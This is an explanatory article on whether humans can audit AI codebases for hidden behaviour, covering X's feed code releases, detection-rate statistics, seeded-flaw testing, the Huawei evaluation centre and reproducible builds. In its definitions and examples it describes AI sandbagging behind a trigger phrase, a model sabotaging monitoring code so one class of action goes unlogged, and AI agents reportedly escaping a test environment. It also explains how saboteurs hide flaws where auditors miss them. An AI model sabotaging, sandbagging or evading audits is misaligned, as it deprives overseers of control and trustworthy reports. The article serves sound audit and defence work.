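# Can humans audit large AI codebases for hidden non-cooperative behaviour?

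## What an AI codebase contains and what auditors look for

In a code audit, people who did not write a piece of software examine it to establish what it does and whether others can rely on it. Auditors of ordinary software look mostly for mistakes. With an AI system, they also look for behaviour that works against the people the system should serve and that a person or another AI system has deliberately hidden. Researchers have begun to measure whether human auditors, alone or with tools, can find such behaviour in millions of lines of software.

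Whether people can audit AI codebases has become a practical question because AI now writes most of the new code at the leading laboratories, and people still have to vouch for it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, warned that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee, and that bugs in that code may be accidental or intentional. The paper's working rule is to assume nothing about whether the system that wrote the code is trustworthy.

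### The layers of an AI codebase

For an auditor, an AI codebase is everything that determines what an AI system does. Source code is only one part of it, and a person can learn much more from reading some parts than others.

| Layer | What it does | What a person can read in it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Feeds examples to a model and adjusts it | What the developers rewarded, though not what the model learned |
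| Serving code | Runs the finished model, then filters or ranks its output | Every explicit rule, threshold and exemption |
| Agent software and prompts | Gives a model tools, permissions and standing instructions | What the model may do, though not what it will choose to do |
| Outside libraries | Supply ready-made functions that strangers wrote | Usually all of the source, if anyone has the time |
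| Build tools and configuration | Turn source code into a running program and set its switches | Scripts and settings, if the owner hands them over |
| Training data | Supplies the patterns that the model picks up | Any single example, but never the whole collection |
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | Numbers, with no instructions among them |

Weights are the hard part to audit. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A training program sets them by showing the network an example, measuring how far off its answer was, adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and no comments explain what each one is for. The code that does the multiplying can be short, and it is the same whether or not the model is honest.

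The layers may also be stored in different places and date from different times. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, keeps separate public GitHub repositories for a model, its chatbot's prompts, the software around its coding agent and the feed of the social network X. As of September 2026, the feed code had last been updated that month, the prompts in November 2025 and the model in August 2024, so an auditor who downloads all four repositories does not get one system as it stood on any one day.

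### Public code and private behaviour: the feed on X

X, formerly Twitter, has published code behind its "For You" feed several times since 2023, each time giving transparency as a reason. In the first release, Twitter published two repositories. It withheld the training data and model weights, citing users' safety and privacy, and left out the code for recommending advertisements. The programmer igorbrigadir notes in *awesome-twitter-algo* that configurations and build tools were also missing.

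Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined that release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Models had learned how to rank posts from records of what users had clicked on and replied to, so the code did not specify it. Without the models, nobody outside the company could find out why a given post reached a given person. The formula for weighing a reply against a like was also missing from the code, because Twitter adjusted it often and stored it elsewhere, and the company had to publish it separately. Reading the code did turn up one substantive finding, that the ranking formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. But Narayanan pointed out that doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its audience, and only the company could know how the boost affected reach.

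By January 2026 X had rebuilt the feed around a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. The new release had the code but no model to run it with, and this time X withheld the formula's coefficients too, "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University said that decisions were moving into neural networks that even the company's own engineers do not understand. In the notes to a further release in May, X (2026) wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, and that it relied mainly on the transformer. That release did include a small working model of about three gigabytes. The accompanying notes on *Phoenix*, as X calls the ranking system, describe it as a miniature, frozen at one moment, whereas the production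 model is larger and keeps training on live data. An auditor could analyse the miniature completely and still not have examined the model that ranks users' feeds.

In July 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to open-source the entire codebase "with no exceptions" and to have outside reviewers confirm that it matches the running system. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, compared this with the unkept promises of 2023. The August 13 release was less than he had promised but still large. TechCrunch's report, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, put the public code at 10 to 15 times its former size. The stated purpose was auditing. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, X's head of product, Keith Coleman, wanted outsiders to examine and criticise the ranking code.

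This time the coefficients were there. The feed scores each post for each viewer by the formula

score = Σ (coefficient of action *i* × predicted probability that this viewer takes action *i*)

and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed the values: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −234 for reporting the post. Some readers concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. The coefficients multiply predictions and not counts, and the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so on a typical post the report term takes away less than half of what the like term adds.

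The readers had the right number but still got the behaviour wrong, because each product multiplies a coefficient in the public file by a probability that comes from the model's weights. Suppose someone at X wanted to bury posts on a certain subject. Anyone who read the code could see a special coefficient for that subject. But adding training examples in which viewers report such posts would raise the predicted probability of a report without changing the published code.

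Reading the code was still useful. Clayton Bax read part of the August release for Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) and found that X's filter for coordinated reply spam ignores threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or the grey badge of a government body. X's announcement had not mentioned these policy decisions, but they were visible among the 370,523 lines. The release did not include the production weights or the prompts that specify what the filter's language model should look for.

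Researchers had to run an experiment to learn how X's feed affects its readers. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and compared them afterwards. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), users given the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities, and the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts while demoting traditional news outlets. The experiment did not require access to source code, but it cannot establish whether anyone at X intended the effect.

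### What counts as non-cooperative behaviour

Non-cooperative behaviour is undisclosed conduct by a program or model that works against the people it should serve. (Game theorists who study programs that read each other's source code before choosing a move use "cooperate" more narrowly.) Disclosed conduct doesn't count, even if people object to it. For example, anyone has been able to look up the exemptions in X's spam filter since August, so an auditor would classify them as policy.

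A backdoor is a planted flaw that stays inactive until a particular input or condition triggers it. For example, a login routine might check passwords correctly but also admit anyone who types a particular string chosen by its author. A hidden loyalty is a standing bias towards a party whose influence the user doesn't know about. A purchasing assistant with a hidden loyalty might compare suppliers fairly except when its maker owns one of them.

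Sabotage of assigned work means doing a job badly on purpose while seeming to do it well. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) includes a test of whether a model can slip subtle bugs into a codebase over time. For example, a laboratory might ask an AI system to improve the program that monitors its other AI systems, and get back a version that runs faster but no longer logs one category of action.

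Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance that hides a model's ability. In Anthropic's example, a model does poorly on a test for dangerous capabilities but shows its full ability when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Anthropic researchers trained a model to sandbag, and its performance on such a test fell to 36.1 per cent of its normal level. Safety training then raised it to 95.6 per cent.

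Software without AI has also been designed to behave differently under test. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software tracked steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure, and compared them with the official test procedure. A car on a test stand follows a fixed pattern of speeds with nobody steering, which hardly ever happens on a road. The EPA's list of affected cars goes back to the 2009 model year, and the agency issued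 its first notice in September 2015. The cars passed for six years because the manufacturer could predict how the regulator would test them.

These categories overlap. A model that sandbags until it receives a trigger phrase also has a backdoor, and Volkswagen's software was in effect loyal to Volkswagen.

They also leave open who is responsible. At Volkswagen it was the vendor, and vendors are hard to audit because they decide what the auditors get to see. An insider, perhaps an employee with a grudge or one who is also paid by someone else, has less control but knows who reviews which files and how closely. An outside intruder generally needs a way in through something the developers already trust, such as a library or a stolen account. AI systems are the newest possibility. A coding model may put a flaw into the software it writes, and a trained model may itself misbehave, either because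 someone tampered with its training or because the training went wrong and nobody noticed. If the training simply went wrong, there is no culprit, so asking who stood to gain doesn't help investigators.

### Why planted flaws are harder to find than mistakes

Accidental flaws turn up in complicated code, in rushed code and where two teams' work meets, so experienced reviewers look there first. Whoever plants a flaw knows this too and can put it somewhere else, perhaps in a dull settings file or a helper script that nobody has opened in a year. Accidental flaws also tend to cause visible errors, such as a crash or a total that doesn't add up. A competent backdoor does nothing until its trigger arrives, so months of normal operation are very little evidence that there isn't one.

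A good record of catching mistakes does not carry over to flaws planted on purpose. A team may know from experience that its detection rate, the share of real flaws it finds, is nine in ten for ordinary bugs. But ordinary bugs occur regardless of where the team looks, while someone planting a flaw will take that into account when deciding where to hide it.

Deliberate sabotage can be disguised as an ordinary bug. Programmers often write "less than" where they meant "less than or equal to", or forget a check. If an auditor finds a check missing from a routine that grants permissions, the code looks the same whether the author forgot it or left it out on purpose. An author who left it out on purpose can apologise, fix the line and keep working in the same files. Anthropic built this into the rules of its sabotage test, in which the attacking model succeeds only if it inserts several consequential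 bugs that survive a simulated two weeks in the codebase and never look suspicious enough to prompt a closer inspection.

A slant in a trained model can also have an innocent explanation. Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher in Hamburg, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of X's code openly showed preferences for Musk's posts, and that a right-wing slant now sits inside the model, so Musk need not ask a programmer to code it. But such a slant could arise without anyone intending it, because a model trained to predict likes and replies will favour whatever provokes them, and anger provokes a lot of them. The research behind Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) likewise found that the feed treats outrage as a sign of interest. A deliberate slant, a careless choice of training target and a choice whose side effects somebody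 noticed and liked could all produce much the same weights. An auditor can show that the slant exists, but needs other evidence, such as emails or a record of who chose the training data, to show that someone wanted it.

### Reviewing a change and auditing a system

Most software review happens one change at a time. A developer submits a proposed change to the codebase, called a pull request, and a colleague or an AI reviewer reads it before it is merged. The changed lines are highlighted, there are rarely many of them, and the reviewer can ask the author what they are for.

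That routine is poorly suited to catching behaviour that someone has spread over several changes. Suppose one pull request lets a settings file switch off a safety filter, for debugging. A month later, another lets the program fetch its settings file from a remote address. Each change looks reasonable on its own, so a careful reviewer might well approve both. Together they allow whoever controls the address to turn off the filter.

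Trębacz and colleagues encountered a non-malicious form of the same problem. Most earlier automatic review gave the model only the changed lines and sometimes a little of the surrounding code. This was fast, but the model often missed how a change interacted with the rest of the codebase. When they gave a GPT-5 model the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. They still call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

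An audit of a whole system begins after all the changes have been made, and nothing marks the lines that matter. Some of the people who wrote the code have left, and some of it was written by versions of a model that no longer runs. The auditor also has to cover material that a review of changed source lines misses, such as the weights, the training data and the settings stored outside the code. X's August release put its users in roughly this position, and Social Media Today reported that Coleman advised them to give a language model the source code and their own account data and ask what was affecting their posts. A user with that question knows what an answer would look like, but an auditor of the whole system has to decide what to look for before starting.

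## Deciding what the audit must be able to detect

An auditor told to "look for anything hidden" can never finish the job, and the client can't tell afterwards whether the auditor did it well. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, begin their framework for studying audits by choosing the attribute that the auditor will measure and a way to judge how well the auditor measures it. They also note that the field lacks clear standards for what makes an audit effective. One of their examples is an incident in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Seven precise questions are easier to answer than one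 vague one, but the answers cover only those seven, and readers need to know who chose them.

An audit for hidden behaviour is meaningful if it meets four requirements. First, the auditors define the behaviour precisely enough that someone could build an example of it. The claim "No setting fetched from outside the company can switch off the safety filter" is precise enough, unlike "the system is trustworthy". Second, the client knows the audit's detection rate for that behaviour. Third, the false alarm rate (the share of sound items wrongly flagged) is low enough for people to follow up the flags. Fourth, at least one possible result would change a decision, such as whether to release a model, delay it or pay for another inspection.

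### What a clean report is worth

A client who receives a clean report wants to know how likely it is that the flaw is there anyway. Let π be the probability of a flaw before the audit (the prior), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(flaw | clean) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

If the prior probability of the flaw is 10 per cent, 100 out of 1,000 such codebases contain it and 900 do not. With a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, an audit that detects 40 per cent of flaws passes 60 of the flawed codebases and 720 of the sound ones. A clean report therefore lowers the probability of the flaw only from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent (60 out of 780). An audit that detects 95 per cent of flaws, with the same false alarm rate, passes only five flawed codebases, so a clean report lowers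 the probability to about 0.7 per cent.

Suppose a laboratory will release a model only if the probability of a particular backdoor is below 2 per cent. With the same prior and false alarm rate, the audit needs a detection rate of at least 85 per cent. The laboratory can work out before hiring anyone that a clean report from the audit with a 40 per cent detection rate would not be enough to justify release.

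People will disagree about the prior, which is usually a guess, but they can still agree on what the audit adds. Whatever the prior was, a clean report multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. That factor is 0.75 for the 40 per cent audit and one sixteenth for the 95 per cent audit. If the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and the report carries no information.

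In one experiment, human auditors did not, overall, distinguish sabotaged AI safety projects from honest ones significantly better than chance. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher carried out ten projects honestly and then produced twelve sabotaged versions with misleading conclusions. Twenty-five auditors spent 90 minutes on each project they were assigned, with AI assistance and the full code and logs. At a threshold of 50 per cent suspicion, they flagged the project in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged work and 17 of 49 audits of honest work.

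With a prior of 10 per cent, these rates and some invented ones lead to the following probabilities:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance of a flaw after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% | 7.7% | 18% |
| 95% | 20% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 55% (Shenoy and colleagues) | 35% | 7.2% | 15% |

False alarms matter more when sabotage is rare. If only 1 per cent of projects were sabotaged and the auditors kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, Shenoy and colleagues calculate that 10,000 audits would produce about 55 correct flags and 3,435 false ones. Changing the threshold for flagging a project would not have helped much. With a threshold of 30 per cent suspicion, the auditors would have caught 82 per cent of the sabotaged projects but also flagged 73 per cent of the honest ones.

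A detection rate therefore means very little without its false alarm rate, since an auditor who flags everything detects everything. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, adds that both rates depend on the whole set-up. When Dong added one sentence to an AI auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 defective programs, up from 10. The share of correct programs it flagged also seemed to rise by about 12 percentage points, though that estimate was uncertain.

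An auditor can also correctly flag a project for the wrong reason. In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects, the auditor did not even partially identify any of the changes that the misleading conclusion depended on. Suspicion may be enough to decide whether to discard a project, but if the plan is to repair the code and keep using it, the relevant detection rate is the share of flaws that auditors can identify.

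### Reading a sample

Auditors who cannot read everything may read a random sample. If they read 500 of a codebase's 10,000 files, there is a 5 per cent chance that the sample includes a backdoor hidden in a single file. The audit's detection rate cannot be higher than that, and it will be lower if readers sometimes fail to recognise the backdoor. If they recognise such flaws 40 per cent of the time, the detection rate is 2 per cent. If the flaw depends on two files that look harmless separately, as in the earlier example of the safety filter, the chance that the sample includes both is about 0.25 per cent.

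The same 500 files are plenty for measuring how common a frequent defect is. If one file in ten lacks a required check on its input, the sample will contain about 50 such files, and the estimate will usually fall between 7 and 13 per cent. Readers will overlook some of these files. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a paper on measuring failures in groups of AI systems, shows that auditors can correct their count if they know what share of failures they find, and otherwise have only a bound. If readers are known to catch 80 per cent of the missing checks and they report 40, the sample probably contains about 50.

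*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) estimates a defect rate from imperfect inspections, but its method needs data from several items, which a backdoor that appears only once can't provide. A team could sample 5 per cent of the code and measure its quality accurately, yet still have almost no chance of finding the backdoor.

### Adding reviewers

If one reviewer has probability *p* of finding a flaw, *n* reviewers who miss things independently of one another have probability

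1 − (1 − p)^n

that at least one of them finds it. Five reviewers with a 30 per cent chance each reach 83 per cent. This makes it look easy to assemble a good audit out of mediocre ones.

The formula fails when some flaws are too hard for any reviewer to find. Suppose each reviewer finds 60 per cent of the flaws in one half of the collection and none in the other half. The average is still 30 per cent, but five reviewers together find 99 per cent of the flaws in the easy half, or just under 50 per cent of the total. Hiring fifty more could not raise that above 50 per cent.

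Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed the same problem in systems that run several versions of a program so that the others can compensate when one fails. Their model includes a measure of how prone programmers are to introduce faults that make the versions fail together. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies the point to AI reviewers, arguing that when two reviewers share blind spots, the chance that both miss a flaw approaches the chance that a single reviewer misses it.

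One reading by Dong's AI auditor caught 10.7 per cent of defective programs. If repeated readings were independent, eight would have caught about 60 per cent, but they caught 30.0 per cent and also flagged 16.0 per cent of correct programs. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five AI code reviewers on 150 samples, and none of them found anything in 19 of the samples.

Human auditors' findings also overlap, though less severely. Shenoy and colleagues scored auditors on identifying the changes that mattered most to the misleading conclusions, with half credit for partial diagnoses. Auditors scored 25 per cent alone, 38 per cent in pairs and 45 per cent in threes. If their findings had been independent, pairs and threes would have scored roughly 44 and 58 per cent. Employing several people still seems a better use of time than employing one for longer, since three 30-minute reports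 together scored 39 per cent and a single 90-minute report scored 25 per cent.

Those combined scores are achievable only if somebody can tell the correct diagnoses from the incorrect ones. About three quarters of the auditors' suggestions about sabotaged projects matched nothing the saboteur had done, and the auditors were only slightly more confident in the correct ones. Adding reviewers increases false alarms as well as detections. Five independent reviewers who each wrongly flag 10 per cent of sound items will together flag 41 per cent of them.

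### Measuring the detection rate with seeded flaws

The direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant flaws and count how many the auditors find. An examiner outside the audit team inserts the flaws into a copy of the codebase, keeps a list of them, and lets the auditors work as usual. Researchers have done this with voting software, and auditing games apply the idea to trained models.

Auditors who find all 30 seeded flaws in a test could still have a substantial miss rate. If their true miss rate were 10 per cent, they would have a 4 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 30) of finding every one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result therefore rules out only miss rates above about 10 per cent. To rule out miss rates above 1 per cent, they would need to find about 300 seeded flaws without missing any. Both limits apply only to flaws like the seeded ones.

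Making realistic flaws is difficult. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The first set was useless because the systems found the errors too easily. Litvak then made harder ones, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system found 71 of the 100, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. A missing permission check in a program may be similarly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

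Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, compared artificial and natural bugs by running eight fuzzers, which are programs that search for bugs by feeding software many altered inputs. In more than 80 years of total processor time, the fuzzers found many of the artificial bugs but none of the 50 known natural ones, so testing them only on artificial bugs would have made them look far better than they were. The artificial bugs tended to sit close to the path that a program normally follows, where the fuzzers soon reached them.

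To measure the false alarm rate, an examiner also needs items without defects, which are harder to produce than they seem. In two of Dong's studies, the AI auditor flagged some supposedly clean items because they contained real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Counting those correct flags as false alarms would have overstated the auditor's false alarm rate.

Auditors may also behave differently in a test than in routine work. Shenoy and colleagues told theirs that half of the projects were sabotaged. Someone who has read sound code for six months and expects more of it may be less suspicious, which would lower both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. An examiner can reduce this problem by occasionally planting flaws in routine work without announcing when.

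### Estimating what remains from two teams' overlap

Auditors can also estimate how many flaws they have missed without planting any. Biologists count fish or deer by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. In software, two teams inspect the same code separately and compare lists. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

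N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so perhaps it found half of all flaws, which would make the total 20. Together the teams found 16 different flaws, so about 4 would remain unfound. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a version of the formula for small numbers, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one at the end. For this example, it gives a total of 19.4.

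This reasoning assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were also rather inaccurate. The paper recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates, and corrects for them using experience from earlier inspections.

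Briand and colleagues wanted the estimate for deciding whether to inspect a document again, and it is a reasonable guide for ordinary defects. But if the codebase in the example also contained three backdoors that neither team could recognise, the teams would still report 12, 10 and 6, and the formula would still give 20.

### When the adversary is better than the examiner

Both methods make an audit look more effective than it is if the person hiding the flaw is more skilled than the people testing the auditors. Seeding only measures how well auditors find flaws that the testers planted. Overlap estimates are based on flaws that at least one team found, and a skilled adversary's flaws are less likely to be among them.

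A real saboteur also needs only one flaw and will choose the one least likely to be found, whereas an examiner usually plants a range of flaws and reports the average detection rate. Before seeing any results, the saboteur in Shenoy and colleagues' study rated how easy each sabotaged project would be to audit. No human or AI auditor identified the sabotage, even partially, in the two attacks the saboteur rated hardest to audit. Human auditors scored about 25 per cent across all the rated attacks. General suspicion did not fall in the same way, although two attacks are too few to conclude much from that.

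This saboteur had unusual advantages, because it had already carried out each project honestly and knew the true result. Auditors with more time or more relevant experience might also do better. But an examiner should not assume that a real adversary is less capable, especially a company insider who knows how the auditors work. It is safer to recruit the most skilled examiners available, let them study the audit procedure, and base decisions on the detection rate for their hardest flaws.

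### What the report should state

A finding of "no problems" is hard to use unless the reader knows what problems the audit could have found. *CleanScore* (2026) is a good example of reporting this openly. It describes a method for auditing whether AI models have an advantage on the published form of test questions, and it gives the method's detection rates in simulated audits with planted advantages. With 200 questions from one well-known mathematics test, the method flagged an advantage of ten percentage points in only 5 per cent of audits. When there was no advantage, it flagged one in at most 0.4 per cent. The paper calls its rule a strict filter against false claims and a weak detector. By Bayes' rule, if the probability of such an advantage was 10 per cent before the audit, a clean report lowers it only to about 9.6 per cent. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) similarly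 holds that nobody can interpret a negative result without knowing how sensitive the test was and how much data it used.

For an AI codebase, the report should state:

- the behaviours that the auditors looked for, and any they agreed to leave out
- which files, models and settings they examined, and how they chose any sample
- the detection rate for each behaviour, with the number of seeded flaws, the margin of error, and who planted them
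- the false alarm rate, and how the examiners established that the sound items were sound
- how far a clean result should lower the odds of a flaw, and which decision that supports

If nobody measured the detection rate, the report should state this. An adversary could use a breakdown of the rate by type of flaw to learn which types the audit is likely to miss, so the full figures may have to stay with the people who make the decision.

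### Deterrence

An audit that misses most flaws can still discourage people from planting them. Suppose someone would gain *G* from an undetected backdoor and lose *L* if an audit exposed it. On average the attempt loses money when

d × L > (1 − d) × G

With a detection rate of 20 per cent, the loss from being caught has to be more than four times the gain from going undetected to deter someone. The loss may well be that large for an engineer who would lose a career, or a company that would lose its largest customers. At 5 per cent, it has to be more than 19 times the gain. So a detection rate too low to make a clean report reassuring may still be high enough to deter someone.

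*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models AI companies that can see how competent their auditor is before deciding whether to cut corners on safety. Competent auditors deter some companies from doing so, though a lower detection rate requires a harsher penalty. Paying auditors only for catching offenders works badly in the model, because companies behave while the auditor is competent and the auditor earns nothing. The auditor then stops investing in better methods, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Outcomes are better when the government pays every auditor and takes the money back from those who missed something they should have found.

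Deterrence depends on exposing the saboteur, and finding the flaw may not do that, since its author can claim it was a mistake. An anonymous intruder has little to fear either. A saboteur who knows what the auditors tend to miss will also care about the detection rate for that kind of flaw, which may be close to zero.

When deterrence works, auditors rarely meet a real case, so their detection rate is harder to measure. Bova suggests judging them partly by whether they spot smaller lapses, provided that the same methods would also reveal serious ones. The examiner can also keep testing auditors with seeded flaws after others have stopped planting real ones.

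## Checking that the code under review is the code that runs

A detection rate applies only to the code the auditors examined. In the earlier example, a clean report from an audit with a 95 per cent detection rate lowered the probability of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If half of all such flaws exist in the running program but not in the source code the auditors read, a clean report from the same auditors lowers the probability only to about 5.6 per cent. Even auditors who never missed a flaw in the source would lower it only to 5.3 per cent.

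### From source code to running program

Anyone who controls a step between the source code and the running program can change what the program does without touching the source code that auditors read. Build scripts first collect the right version of the source and download outside libraries, often by requesting them from a public server by name and version number. A compiler then translates the code into a binary, a file of machine code, which is the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. The company copies the binary to its own servers or its customers' devices, adds settings, and replaces the binary whenever there is an update.

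In 2020 intruders added a backdoor to network-monitoring software made by SolarWinds, an American company. They put a program on the company's build server that waited for a build to start, swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished. Up to 18,000 customers received the backdoored software. An auditor who read SolarWinds's entire repository would not have found the backdoor.

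### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The British government spent a decade trying to check that the source code for telecommunications equipment matched the software running on it, and published the results. In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Its staff looked for flaws in the Huawei products that British phone and broadband companies used.

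Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who all needed British security clearance. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) objected that Huawei was policing itself. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) nevertheless recommended keeping the staff at Huawei, because outsiders would have had trouble accessing the code and the engineers. From 2014 an Oversight Board, chaired by the head of what is now the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), supervised the work.

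For their first six years, the auditors appear to have read only the code that Huawei selected for them. They worked in a building that Huawei had approved to hold all its source code, and they could use test networks modelled on those of British operators. But when the centre first tried to match source code to binaries, in 2011, it failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei did not start releasing its platform code, which the products also needed to run, until March 2012. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, the full code appears to have arrived only from 2017.

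The Board measured the centre's work by the number of products. The only public figure for the amount of code comes from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which told the Intelligence and Security Committee in 2008 that the software in telecommunications equipment contained "over a million lines". GCHQ added that nobody could go through that much code and be sure they had found everything.

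| Year | Staff at year end | Products evaluated | Operators' networks evaluated | Product builds matched to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 | 1 |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 | 8 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 | 8 |

That is about one product per employee in a normal year (the pandemic closed the building for part of 2020). The auditors relied on tools to scan whole products and generally met the NCSC's target of evaluating each relevant product at least every two years. Huawei also made the job bigger by maintaining many versions. In 2019 Britain's four operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, which differed so much that the centre had to analyse a separate codebase for each operator.

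The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why the centre could not match source to binaries. Huawei's build machines still held files left over from earlier builds, including source code. Some of its compilers were long out of date, and some produced different output from the same input or under different machine settings. Components with the same version number had significantly different contents. The centre often could not recreate this environment, so it could not repeat the build. It had matched one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks could not provide. The Board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code the centre examined was the code running in British networks.

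By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was handling each one as a special project for Britain instead of fixing its normal build process.

The code itself was poor. One release of Huawei's 4G base station software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release had only six full copies, but it still contained code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. The centre also counted calls to unsafe copying functions, which, unlike the safe versions, don't check that the data will fit and may overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Huawei's own rules banned these functions, but they made up 11 per cent of the calls for copying memory and 22 per cent of those for copying text in the binary on one circuit board that handled traffic from outside.

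Some of the source code was actively misleading. It contained lines like this one:

`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

This makes the compiler replace a safe function with an unsafe one and discard the size limit, `destMax`. A reviewer who saw the safe function's name elsewhere in the code would reasonably conclude the program checked the size. The Oversight Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

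For 2018 and 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. For 2020, its *Annual Report 2021* credited Huawei with fixing specific problems but found no overall improvement in quality.

According to the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) announced that the 2019 report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. But the NCSC's view was about the flaws that auditors had found, in source code that they mostly could not match to the running equipment. The Board also gave no detection rate for backdoors. Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report*, a critical blog post, asked how many of the flaws others had reported in Huawei products the centre had also found. That overlap would at least have allowed a rough estimate.

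While fixing a set of serious flaws in 2019, Huawei added a command that switched off a product's extra layers of protection. The NCSC blamed poor procedures, and it may well have been right, but a saboteur could have added the same command. At a hearing of Parliament's Science and Technology Committee, Julian Lewis asked whether an adversary who had helped build a system would be more likely to know about backdoors that looked like mistakes. A witness, Professor Martin, agreed that the designer is "always in a much better position".

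### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build turns the same source code into the same binary, bit for bit. Most builds are not reproducible unless someone has worked to make them so. Compilers and packaging tools often record the build time or folder name, and they may process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Two untampered builds of the same source can therefore produce different binaries, and an auditor who finds a difference cannot easily tell whether it is harmless.

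To make and check a reproducible build:

1. The developers publish the exact version of the source, with a list of the compiler and libraries they used and the version of each.
2. They remove accidental variation, for instance by fixing the recorded date and sorting the files before processing them.
3. They build the program and publish its hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one.
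4. Other people build the program from the same source on their own machines and compare hashes.
5. If the hashes differ, they compare the binaries piece by piece until they can explain every difference.
6. Whoever runs the program checks that the installed copy has the same hash too.

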